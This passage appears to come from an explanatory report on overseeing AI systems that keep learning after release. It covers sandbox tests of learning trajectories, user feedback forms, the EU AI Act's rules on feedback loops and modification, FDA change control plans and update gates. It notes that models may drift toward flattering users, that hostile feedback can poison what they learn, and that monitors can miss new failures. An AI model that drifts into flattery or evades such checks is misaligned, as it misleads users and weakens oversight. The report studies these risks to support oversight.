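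Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that such monitors will suffice, because developers tune them on the released version and what the system learns later may cause new kinds of failure. In 2026 they proposed evaluating how a system changes as it learns. Testers would run many copies in a closed test environment and give each a long history of interactions. Some histories would follow a script, some would come from simulated users who react to the system's answers, and in others the system would choose what to do next. Testers would pause each copy's learning at regular intervals, measure its abilities and habits, and then let it continue.

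For a reward model, a tester might simulate six months of weekly updates in a few days and see whether agreement with users keeps rising. Such simulations would show what kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how easily ordinary users or attackers could cause them. They would also supply training data for a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change, so that the developer could pause its learning before it misbehaves.

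Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways this could fail. The system might be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences in early feedback lead to very different behaviour later. It might also have several stable states, and the sandbox might find only some of them. For example, suppose that users reward agreement more as they get used to it, and that if a policy agrees at rate $p$ in one round, its log-odds of agreeing in the next are $6p - 3$. If it starts at 45%, agreement falls each round and settles at about 7%. If it starts at 55%, agreement rises to about 93%. A tester who started every run below 50% would see them all end well, at about 7%, and would not discover the stable state at 93%.

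Test runs can reveal a bad outcome, but no number of good runs can prove that none exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that are easier to predict. One option is an update rule that brings different versions closer together over time. Refitting a reward model on a large pool of old comparisons plus a little new feedback probably has some of this effect. They also suggest blocking further learning once a system has moved beyond the range in which forecasts are reliable. This is still a research programme, and they haven't built the full system. Simulated users also may not change over six months the way real users do.

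### What a rating is about

Tests are less useful if the developer misunderstands the feedback. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with eBay to inspect 40 products with AI features. Of these, 32 asked for feedback, most commonly with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The researchers then had 24 eBay staff assess a selection of the feedback tools and tested their own design on 13 eBay users.

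Some users thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rated the text they had just received, while others thought they rated the whole feature. Users who imagined a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, often skipped the buttons and looked for a way to report it. A reward model trained on thumbs ratings may therefore receive few of the most important complaints. Many products also had no category for reporting bias or offensive content, or hid it in a menu.

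Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs, then offering a short list of reasons and a comment box. Most users liked the list, and several thought a company was more likely to act on feedback that named the problem. For training, a named reason helps separate a complaint about tone from one about accuracy. The study didn't test whether a form can separate liking an answer from finding it useful, but a developer could ask both "Did you enjoy this answer?" and "Did it solve your problem?"

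People might give the same reply to both questions, although those who chose the flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study seem to have distinguished the two to some extent. The second question would probably work better a day later, when the user has tried the chatbot's answer. Such forms don't stop users from replying dishonestly, and hostile users can poison feedback to change what a system learns.

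### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, has specific rules for systems that keep learning after release, but only if they are "high-risk". This category covers listed uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI in some regulated products. It includes tools that rank job applicants, but usually not ordinary coding assistants.

Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must design them to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of possibly biased outputs" affecting "input for future operations", and must address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". The article doesn't specify how much reduction is enough. Paragraph 5 requires protection against data poisoning where appropriate.

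Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, when the system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that keeps learning "shall not constitute a substantial modification" if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and recorded in the technical documentation.

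This is close to gated updating, since the developer must set the limits before learning starts. But for most of the listed uses, including hiring, the Act lets the developer do the assessment itself. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that developers can also choose how broadly to define the changes they foresee, and a broad definition means fewer reassessments later.

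Schnurr gives examples where the line is unclear. A company might retrain its hiring tool on the past year's applications, which could slightly shift its accuracy for different groups. It might adjust the scoring weights or lower the cut-off for the shortlist without retraining anything. In a hospital, an approved update to one system can disrupt others that use its output. If a better risk score for surgical patients is sent to an alarm system designed around the old scores, the alarms could become less reliable even though nobody changed the alarm system. The same could happen to a policy when a developer updates its reward model.

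The Act exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions", and Schnurr finds it unclear whether an A/B test on live users, as in a staged rollout, counts as real-world testing. The Act allows such testing of high-risk systems under set rules, but it seems to have no equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

None of the high-risk requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, including Article 15, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change the wording of Article 43(4), but that paragraph has little practical effect until the requirements apply. Most systems already on the market by then will come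 under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, and it isn't obvious when a system that changes a little every week reaches that point.

### Change plans for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices, set out in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. The plan must describe the changes the manufacturer may make, how it will test them, what results count as a pass, and what benefits and risks it expects (*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*). If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

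Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans for a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, shows how such a plan works. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024 along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second version, which added a new image model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the new version to meet the original targets and to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one.

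Both versions analysed the same 300 patients, none of whom had been in the training data. The new one correctly identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the old one, and had three fewer false alarms. It passed, and the old version remains in use for patients whose lung capacity is unknown. The improvement is too small to rule out chance. The 10-point margin is also generous, since a version that was really several points worse could pass if enough patients took part. (The company that makes Fibresolve took part in the study.)

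Fibresolve illustrates a gate well, but it is a poor example of continual learning because its developers made one planned change and then froze the model again. That seems typical, as Afdideh and colleagues say medical AI products are generally locked once on sale. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". China's regulator is stricter and doesn't allow devices to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

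A gradual loss of accuracy remains hard to detect in the American system because, as Afdideh and colleagues note, the FDA's database collects reports of adverse events, not of slow decline. Developers of chat assistants have the same problem if they rely on complaints, since users may report a dangerous answer but are unlikely to report that answers have become slightly more flattering over several months.

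### Rules written for finished products

Other laws have no procedure for systems that learn. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that much AI regulation treats a model as a finished product. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both apply some rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If a model can gain abilities through use, the computing power used to train it becomes a worse guide to what it can do, and so does an audit done before release.

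Liability also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer who carefully prevents a model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use then gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change without intending it and is least able to detect it, while the developer has the expertise but no longer fully controls the model.

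This problem is much smaller for a shared reward model, because one company collects the feedback, retrains the model and releases the result, and it could be held to account for each of those decisions. Liability is harder to assign when each customer's copy learns separately. Regulators might then want to monitor individual copies, which Wilf-Townsend warns could threaten privacy, or to restrict how developers let their models change. Article 43(4) and the FDA's plans already set such restrictions for the products they cover.

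### Slow corrections and missing tests

Critics of gates object that gates delay good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose a two-week gate delays a fix that would prevent 100 bad answers a day, which allows 1,400 more bad answers. If one update in 50 would cause 100,000 bad answers before anyone noticed, and the gate catches all such updates, it prevents an average of 2,000 bad answers per update, more than the delay allows. At one harmful update in 100, the average falls to 1,000, and the gate does more harm than good. A sensible gate would therefore have a faster route for urgent fixes. The developer could return immediately to a version that has already passed, or make a temporary change to the system's instructions after a shorter check, as long as it tests that change fully afterwards.

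The objection that tests miss what nobody thought to measure is harder to answer. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk about goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. Nobody would reasonably have thought to test for that. The side effect was harmless and easy to notice, but a reward model could just as easily teach a policy to be slightly less frank with anxious people, and few users could tell.

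Open-ended review can find some of these faults. Testers could read a random sample of conversations from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, and describe any differences in their own words. They would need the power to delay a release even if they couldn't name a test it had failed. Otherwise the developer may overrule them, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. Testers could do this for a few releases a year, but not for a new version every five hours.
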